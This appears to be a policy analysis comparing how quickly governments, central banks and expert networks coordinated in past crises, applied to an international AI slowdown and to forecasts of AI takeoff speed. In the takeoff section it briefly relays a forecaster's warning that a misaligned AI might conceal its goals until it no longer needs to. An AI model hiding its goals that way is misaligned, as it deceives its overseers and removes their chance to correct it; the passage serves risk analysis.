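A lack of information does not explain the delay after 30 January, when WHO declared an international public health emergency. Its emergency committee said that countries could still stop the virus if they found and isolated cases early. Most governments did little until March, and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response later called February "a lost month". On 11 March, 41 days after the declaration, WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic. It had by then recorded 118,000 cases in 114 countries.

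The panel said governments did not act because they did not fully understand the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences were uncertain. The declaration may have sounded mild, since the committee had recommended no travel restrictions. The word "pandemic" got more attention than the formal declaration, although the regulations did not define a pandemic.

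Truman describes a similar delay before Lehman Brothers failed, when officials had evidence of trouble but did not agree on how serious it was. In both crises, governments were warned weeks or months before anyone proposed joint action on the scale required. A faster warning would have helped in January 2020, but by February governments had already been warned.

### Meetings by video and the suspension of debt payments

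G7 leaders met by video on 16 March 2020, five days after WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic, and G20 leaders met ten days later. In 2008, G20 leaders first met 61 days after Lehman failed. They were much faster in 2020 counting from 11 March (15 days), but hardly faster counting from WHO's emergency declaration (56 days). Meeting by video saved the time needed to arrange travel and a venue, but leaders still had to decide that a meeting was necessary.

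The G7's statements contained few new commitments. The leaders asked their health and finance ministers to coordinate every week, and the finance ministers repeated that commitment on 24 March. The leaders also said they fully supported WHO in leading the response to outbreaks. President Donald Trump, one of those leaders, suspended American funding for WHO in April.

In a joint statement, the G20 leaders promised a united front, said they were injecting more than $5 trillion into the world economy, and told their finance ministers to draw up an action plan (G20, 2020). The total was the sum of what governments were spending at home, as it was when the leaders announced the same figure in London in 2009.

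The suspension of debt payments was a more substantial agreement. The IMF and the World Bank called for it on 25 March, and the G7 finance ministers supported it on 14 April, according to the OECD. The G20 agreed to it the next day, and the suspension began on 1 May, as the World Bank (2020) announced. Governments therefore took 21 days to agree and another 16 to start the suspension.

Any deal on poor countries' debt had to include China, which does not belong to the Paris Club, the group through which Western creditor governments usually negotiate. The Bretton Woods Project (2020), which monitors the IMF and the World Bank, reports that the G20 reached agreement after China promised to follow the club's approach. In their communiqué, the G20 (2020) finance ministers described a common list of terms for all government lenders. The common terms reassured each lender that the money it left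 with a poor country would not go to repay another government.

The G20's agreement to suspend debt payments was easy to carry out. A creditor only had to stop collecting payments for a time, and the borrower would know at once if it did not. By February 2022, 48 of the 73 eligible countries had taken part and postponed an estimated $12.9 billion in payments, according to the World Bank (2022). Paris Club members accounted for $4.6 billion of this, so nearly two thirds came from other creditors. The G20 could only ask private lenders to join.

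### One hundred days to a ceasefire resolution

On 23 March 2020, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global ceasefire so that medics and aid workers could reach people in war zones. Gowan (2020), in *The UN at Crossroads of COVID-19*, reports that within two weeks warring parties in eleven countries had shown some interest, though those in Libya and Ukraine kept fighting. In the same weeks, the United States and China were blocking each other in the Security Council.

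Council members began negotiating a resolution to support the appeal in early April. None fundamentally opposed a ceasefire, but the United States, Russia and Britain refused to limit their counter-terrorism operations. The final text settled this main military objection by exempting fighting against groups such as Islamic State and al-Qaeda.

A dispute over who was to blame for the pandemic held up the resolution. The United States at first wanted the text to say "Wuhan virus". Trump accused WHO of failing to challenge China early in the outbreak, and announced in May that the United States would leave the organisation. According to Michigan Public (2020), the State Department wanted the resolution to mention "transparency" and leave out WHO, while China wanted it to name WHO. Gowan explains that China wanted to avoid any criticism of its handling of the outbreak, but also saw a chance to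 embarrass the United States for abandoning WHO.

In early May, diplomats from both countries were ready to accept an indirect reference to the UN's "specialized health agencies". The US government rejected even that on 8 May, as CNN (2020) reported, and the talks stopped until late June. Some Council members wanted a vote to see whether either country would use its veto, but France and Tunisia, which were leading the negotiations, declined to call one.

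The Council adopted Resolution 2532 unanimously on 1 July, 100 days after Guterres's appeal. The resolution did not mention WHO or transparency, but it cited a General Assembly resolution that recognised WHO's crucial role. This gave China an indirect acknowledgement of WHO while sparing the United States an explicit one. The General Assembly had passed that resolution on 2 April, so the basis for this compromise had existed for 90 days. Restrictions on meeting do not explain the delay either, because Council members could vote in writing under temporary rules from mid-March, according to UN News (2020).

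In September 2001 the Council had avoided a similar argument by leaving terrorism undefined in Resolution 1373. Leaving out disputed words works only if each side wants the resolution more than it wants the words. According to a diplomat whom Gowan quotes, neither the United States nor China wanted the 2020 resolution that much. Mentioning WHO had not been a problem in September 2014, when the Council unanimously passed a resolution on Ebola that recognised WHO's leading role. A record 130 states sponsored it. The United States and China were working together against Ebola, and neither blamed the other for the outbreak.

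The resolution asked all warring parties to stop fighting for at least 90 days, but Gowan found that it had no observable effect. The only rebel group that showed any interest, in Colombia, had already paused its attacks in the spring. That group and another in the Philippines had both given up their ceasefires after little more than a month. The Council would have had to act in April to support them, so even the compromise that failed in May would have come too late.

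A prompt resolution might not have achieved much either. Many governments and rebels were fighting over local disputes that the virus did not change, and mediators could not travel to help them agree on terms. Gowan's employer, the International Crisis Group, had publicly supported the ceasefire appeal, which makes his low opinion of its results more credible. The episode is therefore better evidence of how long rivalry can delay an agreement than of how many people died because of the delay.

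### Sharing data and competing for supplies

Scientists moved much faster than diplomats. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January. A laboratory in Shanghai submitted a complete sequence to an open database on 5 January, and it became public on 11 January. By 20 January, when there were fewer than 600 known cases worldwide, an international fund for epidemic research, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, was sponsoring some of the first vaccine candidates. Several candidates were in advanced trials by July.

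Nine days passed between the first nearly complete sequence of the virus's genome and the publication of one that researchers elsewhere could use. Once it was online, anyone could copy it without leaving less for others.

In February WHO warned that deliveries of masks and protective suits could take four to six months. By March factories could meet only about 60% of the need, and by April 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies or medicines. Governments could have agreed on who should get the available masks first, although no agreement could have produced the missing ones that month. The panel found that no international system existed for setting these priorities.

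Each government could gain by acting alone, as with the AI pause in Gan's example, because keeping supplies at home protected its own hospitals whatever the others did. But export bans are public, so better verification would not have helped. Governments needed shared stockpiles, or rules accepted before the shortage for dividing supplies.

In April 2020, WHO and its partners launched COVAX to buy vaccines for rich and poor countries together, aiming for two billion doses by the end of 2021. The first deliveries came in February 2021, about ten months after the launch. By mid-March, COVAX had shipped 30 million doses, or 1.5% of its target.

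Developing and testing vaccines took much of those ten months, and no diplomatic agreement could have removed that wait, but governments could influence which countries received doses first. The Independent Panel found that COVAX lacked enough early money to secure supplies, while richer governments signed their own contracts with manufacturers. By May 2021, several high-income countries had secured enough doses to cover 200% of their populations, and fewer than 1% of people in the poorest countries had received a first dose.

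It made sense for each government to order more doses than it needed while nobody knew which vaccines would work. If a government ordered enough for its whole population from each of two companies, and each vaccine had an even chance of success, there was still a one in four chance that it would get nothing. Once several vaccines had succeeded, this risk no longer justified keeping the surplus. Because doses were scarce, some countries had to wait, and competition between governments meant that the poorest waited longest.

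Governments were also reluctant to share technology. In May 2020 WHO set up a pool for sharing patents, data and manufacturing knowledge about COVID-19 products. Forty-one countries supported it in principle, but a year later the pool had received no contributions.

### What governments have built since

After the emergency, governments negotiated two sets of rules in parallel. The quicker was a set of amendments to the International Health Regulations. The United States proposed a package of changes in January 2022, and other governments' proposals brought the total to more than 300. WHO's governing body, the World Health Assembly, adopted a much shorter list by consensus on 1 June 2024. That same month, *No time to gamble* (2024), by the two chairs of the Independent Panel, argued that reform was moving too slowly to prevent another pandemic as destructive as COVID-19.

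The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, more than five and a half years after the emergency declaration. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, explains that they did not need national ratification because changes to the regulations bind every member that does not object in time. In 2022, the assembly had also cut the waiting period for amendments from 24 months to 12.

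The shorter period had a drawback. Eleven states rejected the amendments, and seven of them said they needed their parliaments' approval first. The United States, whose proposals had started the process, also rejected them and gave no sign that it would reconsider.

The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations do little to speed up international alerts. They add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which the WHO director-general can declare only for an event that is already an international emergency. Governments rejected an "early action alert" for outbreaks that are not yet international emergencies, which might have been useful in the first three weeks of January 2020. WHO must still consult the affected government before publishing information about an outbreak. Other amendments cover finance and access to medical products, which are more closely related to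 the problems of scarcity.

The second project was a new treaty. The panel called for one in May 2021, and the assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement four years later, on 20 May 2025. The agreement will be legally binding only on states that ratify it, and they cannot begin to do so until the assembly adopts an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, which the negotiators left for later.

Under this annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in exchange for fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. The assembly was due to settle the text in May 2026 but gave negotiators another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the competing plans that the African countries and the European Union presented in July. Both plans would use a network of laboratories and binding contracts,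 but they differ on where to keep samples and data, on what terms to share them, and when a company would owe something in return. Governments also disagree on whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms for WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer.

A September session of the PABS negotiations ended without consensus, and some delegations saw no reason to hurry because so much was at stake, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits at the next session, which ended on 13 November, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The negotiators still aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to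 finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

The annex could speed up or slow down a future response. Countries have more reason to report a new virus if they expect vaccines in return. But in January 2020 researchers could use the published genome immediately, without signing anything. Having to accept a contract first would have delayed the part of the response that worked best. If the assembly adopts the annex on schedule, governments will have negotiated for six years since the panel called for a treaty, and ratification will only then begin.

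## Why technocratic networks coordinate faster than heads of government

Four days after WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic, six central banks jointly made it cheaper for banks outside the United States to borrow dollars. The UN Security Council took 112 days from WHO's announcement to pass its first resolution on the pandemic. A common explanation is that the central bankers belonged to a technocratic network, in which specialist officials from different countries deal with each other directly instead of going through heads of government.

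### Where the idea comes from

Keohane and Nye (1974), in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, argued against treating each state as a single actor, because parts of different governments deal directly with one another without close control by cabinets or chief executives. Officials who meet regularly get to know one another, while departments of the same government often disagree. A finance ministry may therefore find it easier to work with another country's finance ministry than with its own foreign ministry. Anne-Marie Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004) applied a similar argument to regulators, judges and legislators.

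*Introduction*, Haas's (1992) opening essay in a journal issue on expert networks, focuses on what experts believe. It defines an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Leaders who do not understand a technical problem turn to these experts for advice. If experts in several countries give the same advice, their governments come to want similar things and have less to negotiate.

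Haas was explaining why policies converge, not how quickly they do. His essay also distinguishes bank regulators, whom Ethan Kapstein studied in the same issue, from true epistemic communities. Most of the evidence that networks are fast comes from central bankers and regulators, so it supports Keohane and Nye's account of working contacts more than Haas's account of shared beliefs.

### Officials and leaders in the same crisis

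Comparing officials with politicians within the same crisis holds the event constant. In this table, "political leaders" includes the ambassadors and finance ministers who acted for them.

| Crisis and starting date | Central banks' first joint measure | Political leaders' first joint statement | Political leaders' first substantial measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, 11 September | 1 day (swap line for the ECB) | 1 day (NATO and the Security Council) | 17 days (Resolution 1373) |
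| 2008, 15 September | 3 days (swap lines extended) | Within 14 days (G7 support for the American bank rescue) | 27 days (euro area approach to rescuing banks) |
| 2020, 11 March | 4 days (cheaper dollar loans) | 5 days (G7 video meeting) | 35 days (debt payments suspended) |

In each crisis, central banks acted before politicians or at the same time. In 2001 and 2020, politicians issued statements almost as quickly and fell behind only on measures that required more of them. The size of the gap in 2008 depends on which politicians are counted. According to Truman, the G7 publicly endorsed the American plan to rescue banks before Congress first rejected it on 29 September, two weeks after Lehman Brothers failed. Euro area leaders agreed on their approach a day before the Federal Reserve removed the first limits on its swap lines, but G20 leaders took 199 days to agree on their financing.

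The table also cannot show whether the difference in speed comes from the people or from their tasks, because central bankers were lending money against collateral while the Security Council was imposing legal duties on every state.

### Seven possible reasons for the speed

Central bankers often have authority that a legislature gave them long before the crisis. The Fed could open swap lines in 2008 without asking Congress, whereas Congress took five years to approve the IMF's quota reform. But the Fed had the same authority in August 2007 and still took 119 days to open a line for the ECB.

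Officials who meet often save time in a crisis because they already know whom to call and whether to trust them. Central bank governors meet every two months at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. These meetings can also spread a mistake. Truman cites a recollection by Mervyn King, who was governor of the Bank of England in September 2007. That month, King recalled, bank regulators told the governors in Basel that the American market in subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) was not "sufficiently large to bring down major banks".

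Officials who agree on what is wrong bargain faster because they have fewer remedies to argue about. Central bankers had no such agreement in July 2008, when the Fed enlarged its swap line for the ECB and the ECB raised interest rates. Sheets and colleagues describe the rate increase as essentially declaring the crisis over. After Lehman failed, the Fed's policy committee increased the number of rich-country swap-line partners from two to ten with little debate.

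Officials also save time if they already have an instrument to use. Central banks had used swap lines since the 1960s, originally to trade in currency markets, and around 2000 began adapting them to supply banks with dollars. In October 2008 the IMF had no comparable fast loan for well-run emerging economies. It created one only after learning that the Fed was about to lend to four such economies, and no country used it. Sheets and colleagues suspect that the IMF would otherwise have been slower to act.

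Having fewer participants helps because each one can delay the rest, but the form of the agreement also matters. Suppose that each of 19 governments has a 95% chance of being ready to agree on a given day, independently of the others. A body that needs unanimity has a 38% chance of reaching a decision that day, whereas separate contracts, like those the Fed signed, could go ahead with about 18 of the 19. The number of participants does not fully determine speed, since NATO's 19 members agreed within 31 hours in 2001, while a quarrel between two members held up the Security Council in 2020.

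If officials can reverse a decision, they can take it before they are sure it is right. A swap ends within about three months, and the Fed could refuse the next draw if a borrower's policies deteriorated. Interest rate cuts are legally just as easy to reverse, yet central banks took 23 days after Lehman to make one together. A cut would have meant the ECB reversing its own July rise, and reversals can be embarrassing. According to Truman, Ben Bernanke told colleagues that the ECB was "somewhat painted" into a corner and that a joint cut would help it get out.

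Officials can change position more easily when their talks get little publicity. Khrushchev's public demand over Turkey left Kennedy no chance to talk privately to the Turks, but a central banker can drop a proposal without voters or markets noticing. The Fed did not release the full transcripts of its 2008 meetings until early 2014. Once the terms of the swap lines were settled, publicity became useful, and central banks announced them simultaneously and in similar language to reassure the markets.

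The slow start in 2007 is the best test of these explanations. The central banks already had the authority, the contacts, a swap agreement from 2001, few partners, reversible loans and private meetings, but they lacked a shared view of how serious the shortage was. The other six conditions therefore seem to let officials act quickly once they agree on the problem, but don't bring about that agreement. Expertise doesn't guarantee it either. WHO's emergency committee, for example, split over the new coronavirus in January 2020. However, the panic after Lehman was far worse than anything in 2007, so fear may have mattered as much as a shared view of the problem.

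### The same officials on a harder task

Central bankers and regulators took much longer to write the Basel III rules after the 2008 crisis. The rules set how much of a bank's funding must come from shareholders, whose money absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Governors and heads of supervision announced the main requirements on 12 September 2010, 727 days after Lehman failed, and gave banks until January 2019 to meet these in full.

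Truman calls this timetable impressively short, and it was quick for international rules. The previous version, Basel II, took five years from the first proposal in 1999 to publication in 2004. The long transition was deliberate, because banks that had to raise capital at once might have cut lending during a weak recovery. The officials' negotiating time is a fairer comparison with the swap lines, but they still needed two years, far longer than the three days for the swap lines.

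The last part of Basel III took until December 2017, largely because of a dispute over who would bear the cost. Large banks could use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were, and regulators wanted to limit how far those estimates could fall below a standard formula. For example, a bank's loans might amount to €50 billion of risk under the standard formula but only €20 billion under its own model. With a capital requirement of 7%, the bank would need €1.4 billion from shareholders under its model. The final rules set a minimum of 72.5% of the standard figure, which would raise the bank's requirement to about €2.5 billion but add nothing for a bank that already uses the standard formula.

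French and German officials resisted a strict limit because their large banks relied heavily on such models. Friendly contact in Basel could not remove the differences in what the rule would cost each country. Governments then had to put the agreement into national law, and in March 2020 the Basel officials postponed its start from January 2022 to January 2023 because of the pandemic.

A swap line left both sides better off and could end in weeks, whereas Basel III permanently distributed costs among competitors. Haas reports a similar pattern in John Ikenberry's study of the British and American economists who planned the economic settlement after the Second World War. They could agree only on matters "removed from the political whirl".

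Heads of government can act very quickly when they control what they are promising. Kennedy and eight advisers agreed on the secret offer over Turkey on a Saturday evening, and his brother delivered it that night. In 1967 Johnson settled three hotline replies in a total of 81 minutes. Leaders can also end a dispute among officials, as several European leaders did in London in 2009 when they ordered their staff to accept new IMF reserve assets. Speed seems to depend more on whether negotiators can deliver what they offer without asking anyone else than on their rank.

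### Objections to relying on networks

Networks mostly connect countries that already trust each other. The Fed, for example, did not give swap lines to China or Russia. But rival governments are the ones that most need a fast channel in a war scare. Networks can include rivals for some purposes. China joined the Basel Committee, which drafts bank capital rules, in 2009 and helped negotiate Basel III.

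According to Adler (1992), American specialists developed the ideas on which the US government based its nuclear arms control negotiations with the Soviet Union. These ideas led to the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Adler also says the specialists belonged to several factions that shared some common ground, so a network can be influential without being united. But the specialists first persuaded their own government, and diplomats then had to persuade Moscow. The case shows that experts can prepare an agreement between rivals over many years, but not that they could reach one in days.

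Another objection is that nobody elected these officials. In the 1970s Keohane and Nye cited an essay in which Karl Kaiser called transnational relations a threat to the democratic process. Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice-chairman in 2008, later said the programme for emerging economies had put the committee in the "uncomfortable" position of judging other countries' policies. Defenders reply that legislatures gave the officials their powers and can take them back. Slaughter proposed making networks more visible and holding officials accountable at home for what they do abroad. The defenders' reply is reasonable for a short loan but weaker for a decision that voters cannot undo. Transcripts published after more than five years also come too late to influence anything.

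Officials also need political backing. The Fed consulted the Treasury and the State Department before it lent to emerging economies. Congress later repealed some of the other powers that American authorities had used in the crisis, and Truman reports that many former officials regret the repeal. A network may therefore be fast in one crisis and slower in the next because politicians disliked what it did.

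The evidence for the theory is also narrow. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most research had concentrated on groups of scientists and on single cases. Researchers are more likely to choose a network that visibly influenced policy than one that governments ignored, so the literature probably overstates networks' effectiveness.

### What a network for AI would need

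To act as fast as the central banks, an AI network would need officials in each country who can reach one another at any hour, have already agreed on which test results count as dangerous, and have a prepared measure and the legal power to use it. The easiest measure to approve quickly would probably be a temporary one, such as a halt to a training run that, like the swap lines of September 2001, expires after 30 days unless both sides renew it.

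AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. *Safer together*, an article published by the OECD's AI observatory, suggests that these institutes could provide a rapid international response to AI failures. To do so, they would need protocols for sharing data, evaluating systems jointly and communicating in an emergency.

The international network of AI safety institutes has grown slowly. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its members planned to hold their first meeting in San Francisco that November, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name and became the International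 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and Britain's new role as coordinator.

In July 2026, 26 months after the launch, the members met again in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute, the guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep proper records. The members plan to work next on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

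This work could eventually help members reach a shared diagnosis. If two institutes test the same model in the same way, they are less likely to spend the first week of a crisis arguing about the result. But the network's guidance is about measurement, and agreeing on how to test a model does not give anyone the power to halt its training. Members also have reasons to withhold information. Canada's institute has argued for openness about methods while keeping back sensitive material, such as data on biological weapons or ways to defeat a model's safeguards.

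Pairs of countries may develop closer working ties before the whole network does. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership to share information on the risks of the most advanced AI, explore staff exchanges and coordinate evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Staff exchanges are an inexpensive way to build the personal contacts that Keohane and Nye considered important. But Britain and Canada are close allies, so their partnership does little to address the exclusion of rivals.

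China is not a member. In February 2025 it launched its own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at the time of an AI summit in Paris. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the association mainly represented China in international discussions and did not appear to be set up to test advanced models. An American institute that wanted a second opinion on an alarming test result would therefore have needed a different Chinese partner. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the association brings together leading experts but faces obstacles to influencing policy.

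China has put more diplomatic effort into a separate organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to People's Daily's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). This conventional diplomacy between governments took a year from China's first proposal to the signing. By August the organisation had 38 members, and Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

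The United States and China have agreed to set up an incident channel, but a communication link is only one part of a network. Chatham House considers cooperation on AI nearly impossible now and thinks lasting governance may emerge only in response to a crisis. In the six weeks after Lehman failed in 2008, the Fed expanded its network from two swap partners to fourteen, but it had worked with most of those central banks for decades. The American and Chinese AI institutes have no comparable history.

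## How much time an AI takeoff might leave

Nobody knows whether an intelligence explosion would leave governments weeks, months or years to agree on a slowdown. Forecasters disagree about how fast it would run. Even if they agreed, they could still estimate different takeoff windows, because the window also depends on when governments receive a credible warning and on which AI capability would make a slowdown too late.

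The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, uses two milestones that help to separate these choices. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superintelligence is further ahead of the best humans than they are of the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If *L* is the time between the two milestones, the window is

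*W = L − w − e*

where *w* is how long after the automated coder the warning becomes credible, and *e* is how long before superintelligence a slowdown would already come too late.

Suppose *L*, the length of the takeoff, is 24 months. If the warning is immediate and the deadline is superintelligence, governments have all 24 months. If they accept the warning only after six months, they have 18. If a slowdown must also begin six months before superintelligence, they have 12. Under those same conditions, a 12-month takeoff would leave them no time.

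The warning could also come before the automated coder, which would make *w* negative. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. If he is right, a government convinced in December 2026 would have about two years before then.

The deadline is harder to settle. It could be when AI can do all AI research without people, because progress would no longer depend on people a government could easily observe or restrain. It could also be when AI reaches superintelligence. Kokotajlo also warns that a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend) might hide those goals until it no longer needs to, in which case the deadline could pass without anyone noticing.

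### Estimates of takeoff speed

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI algorithms without any additional chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

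Their result depends on how strongly better AI and more research labour reinforce each other. After the evaluation group METR reported on recent progress, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that he now expects AI research to be automated much sooner. He is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. AI labour has already made research about twice as fast without reaching that limit, which he thinks rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but the limit could still appear later.

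The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives more weight to "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The crucial number is *b*, the time one doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. If *b* is below 1, each doubling comes faster than the last. The table shows how long five doublings, a 32-fold increase, would take if the first took four months, an invented figure.

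| Value of *b* | Where the value comes from | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Median in the *AI 2027* forecast | 11 months |
| 1.0 | Every doubling takes equally long | 20 months |
| 1.2 | Median in the December 2025 model | 30 months |

The 1.2 figure is calculated as if only research taste improves. More chips and better coding would speed up the takeoff, so it is faster in the full model than the last row implies. The uncertainty is also large, with *b* below 1 in 38% of the simulations.

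Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, ran the model with his own parameters and got a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year, and a 43% chance that it would follow within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His median estimate of the gap was about two years, and Kokotajlo's was about a year and a half.

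The project's summer 2026 revision makes very fast takeoffs less likely because it accounts for the need to retrain a model before a company benefits from a better algorithm, which the earlier version ignored. A third forecaster added a further delay for unknown steps that researchers cannot do in parallel, and assigned a 25% probability to a minimum takeoff time of six months. All these forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows them down.

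The AI Futures Project's forecasts of when a takeoff might start have been unstable. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model had. Three months later, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. That shift of more than a year is as long as many of the windows in question, so governments could not plan around a date.

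A simpler model puts the start of a takeoff later. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output still rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. A later start would give governments more time to prepare, but they might not have much more time to react once the takeoff began.

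### What could make a takeoff slower

Most arguments that progress would be slower concern experiments. A company with a million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips, so each additional researcher would help less. Davidson adds that some algorithms may work only at larger scales than anyone has tried, so even very clever researchers could not discover them without more computing power.

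Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months. A takeoff lasting weeks would therefore have to run almost entirely on chips already installed. Shortages of energy and chips could also make AI progress level off. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes this as one of three possible futures but considers it unlikely because it sees no levelling off yet.

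People can also be a bottleneck. At Anthropic, AI now writes code faster than staff can review it. A company could remove this bottleneck by dropping the review, but it would then know less about what its systems were doing.

Slow adoption outside the AI companies is a weaker limit on the speed of a takeoff, because an AI company can automate its own research while hospitals and banks are still deciding whether to buy the product. Kokotajlo expects society to change more slowly than AI's speed would suggest, because people still think at their usual pace. That would give states more time only if the danger came from widespread use, for example if an army had to build and deploy new weapons before its lead became decisive.

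### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and does not measure how much faster research became. In a risk report published in August, the company said that AI had significantly sped up its research but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

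The two statements fit together. If AI did a share *p* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would speed up by a factor of

*1 / (1 − p)*

which is 1.35 for a share of 26%, 10 for 90% and 100 for 99%. The real figures will differ, since AI takes some time and also helps people with the remaining work. But the formula shows why most of the acceleration could come near the end. A government that waited to see research running several times faster would get its warning when the automation was nearly complete.

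Surveys of staff give higher numbers, but they are hard to interpret. In April 2026, Anthropic employees reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. The earlier survey, however, covered only 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool. METR (2026) urges great caution with such self-reports and notes that a large rise in lines of code is hard to translate into research progress. METR's own experiment found a gain of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

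The most striking evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The company's chief scientist published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models, loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, and then by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

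That does not prove that AI caused the change. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, the curve is steep because delayed progress arrived all at once, and it should flatten again. This explanation fits the timing well, and a few more models should show whether it is right.

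Loss also misses the capabilities that models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they learn to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Conversely, METR noted on 5 December that two capability indices had not broken from their trends as the loss data had, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

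Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities did speed up earlier, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's jump may be the same gain from training models to reason, arriving a year later, and AIs doing research may have had little to do with it.

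### Evidence of remaining limits

Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, included a survey about the model's research ability. According to METR, only 4 of 18 respondents thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the software around it. Epoch AI found no acceleration in AI progress on one measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. This may be because developers have not focused recent reinforcement learning on such conditions.

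Choosing good experiments may be less of an obstacle. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable results. The AI Futures Model's fastest takeoffs depend on this skill. Overall, the evidence from 2026 that AI does a growing share of the work is strong, but the evidence that the feedback loop is already accelerating is much weaker.

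The loss data also show that a warning can arrive late. The trend broke in February, but OpenAI did not publish the figures until 22 November, about nine months later. Outside experts then disagreed about the cause. Financial officials were in a similar position in the year before Lehman Brothers failed.

### The American lead over China as a second clock

The United States could slow down alone for a while without losing its lead. Epoch AI puts China's average lag at about seven months, a figure Finke also uses. The AI Futures Project gets a similar figure from Epoch's capability index, close to the six months it had predicted in *AI 2027*. If American developers stopped and Chinese developers kept their recent pace, China would catch up in roughly seven months. That period is the catch-up time *T* in Gan's condition for a safe pause, well below the 12 months in Gan's illustrative calibration.

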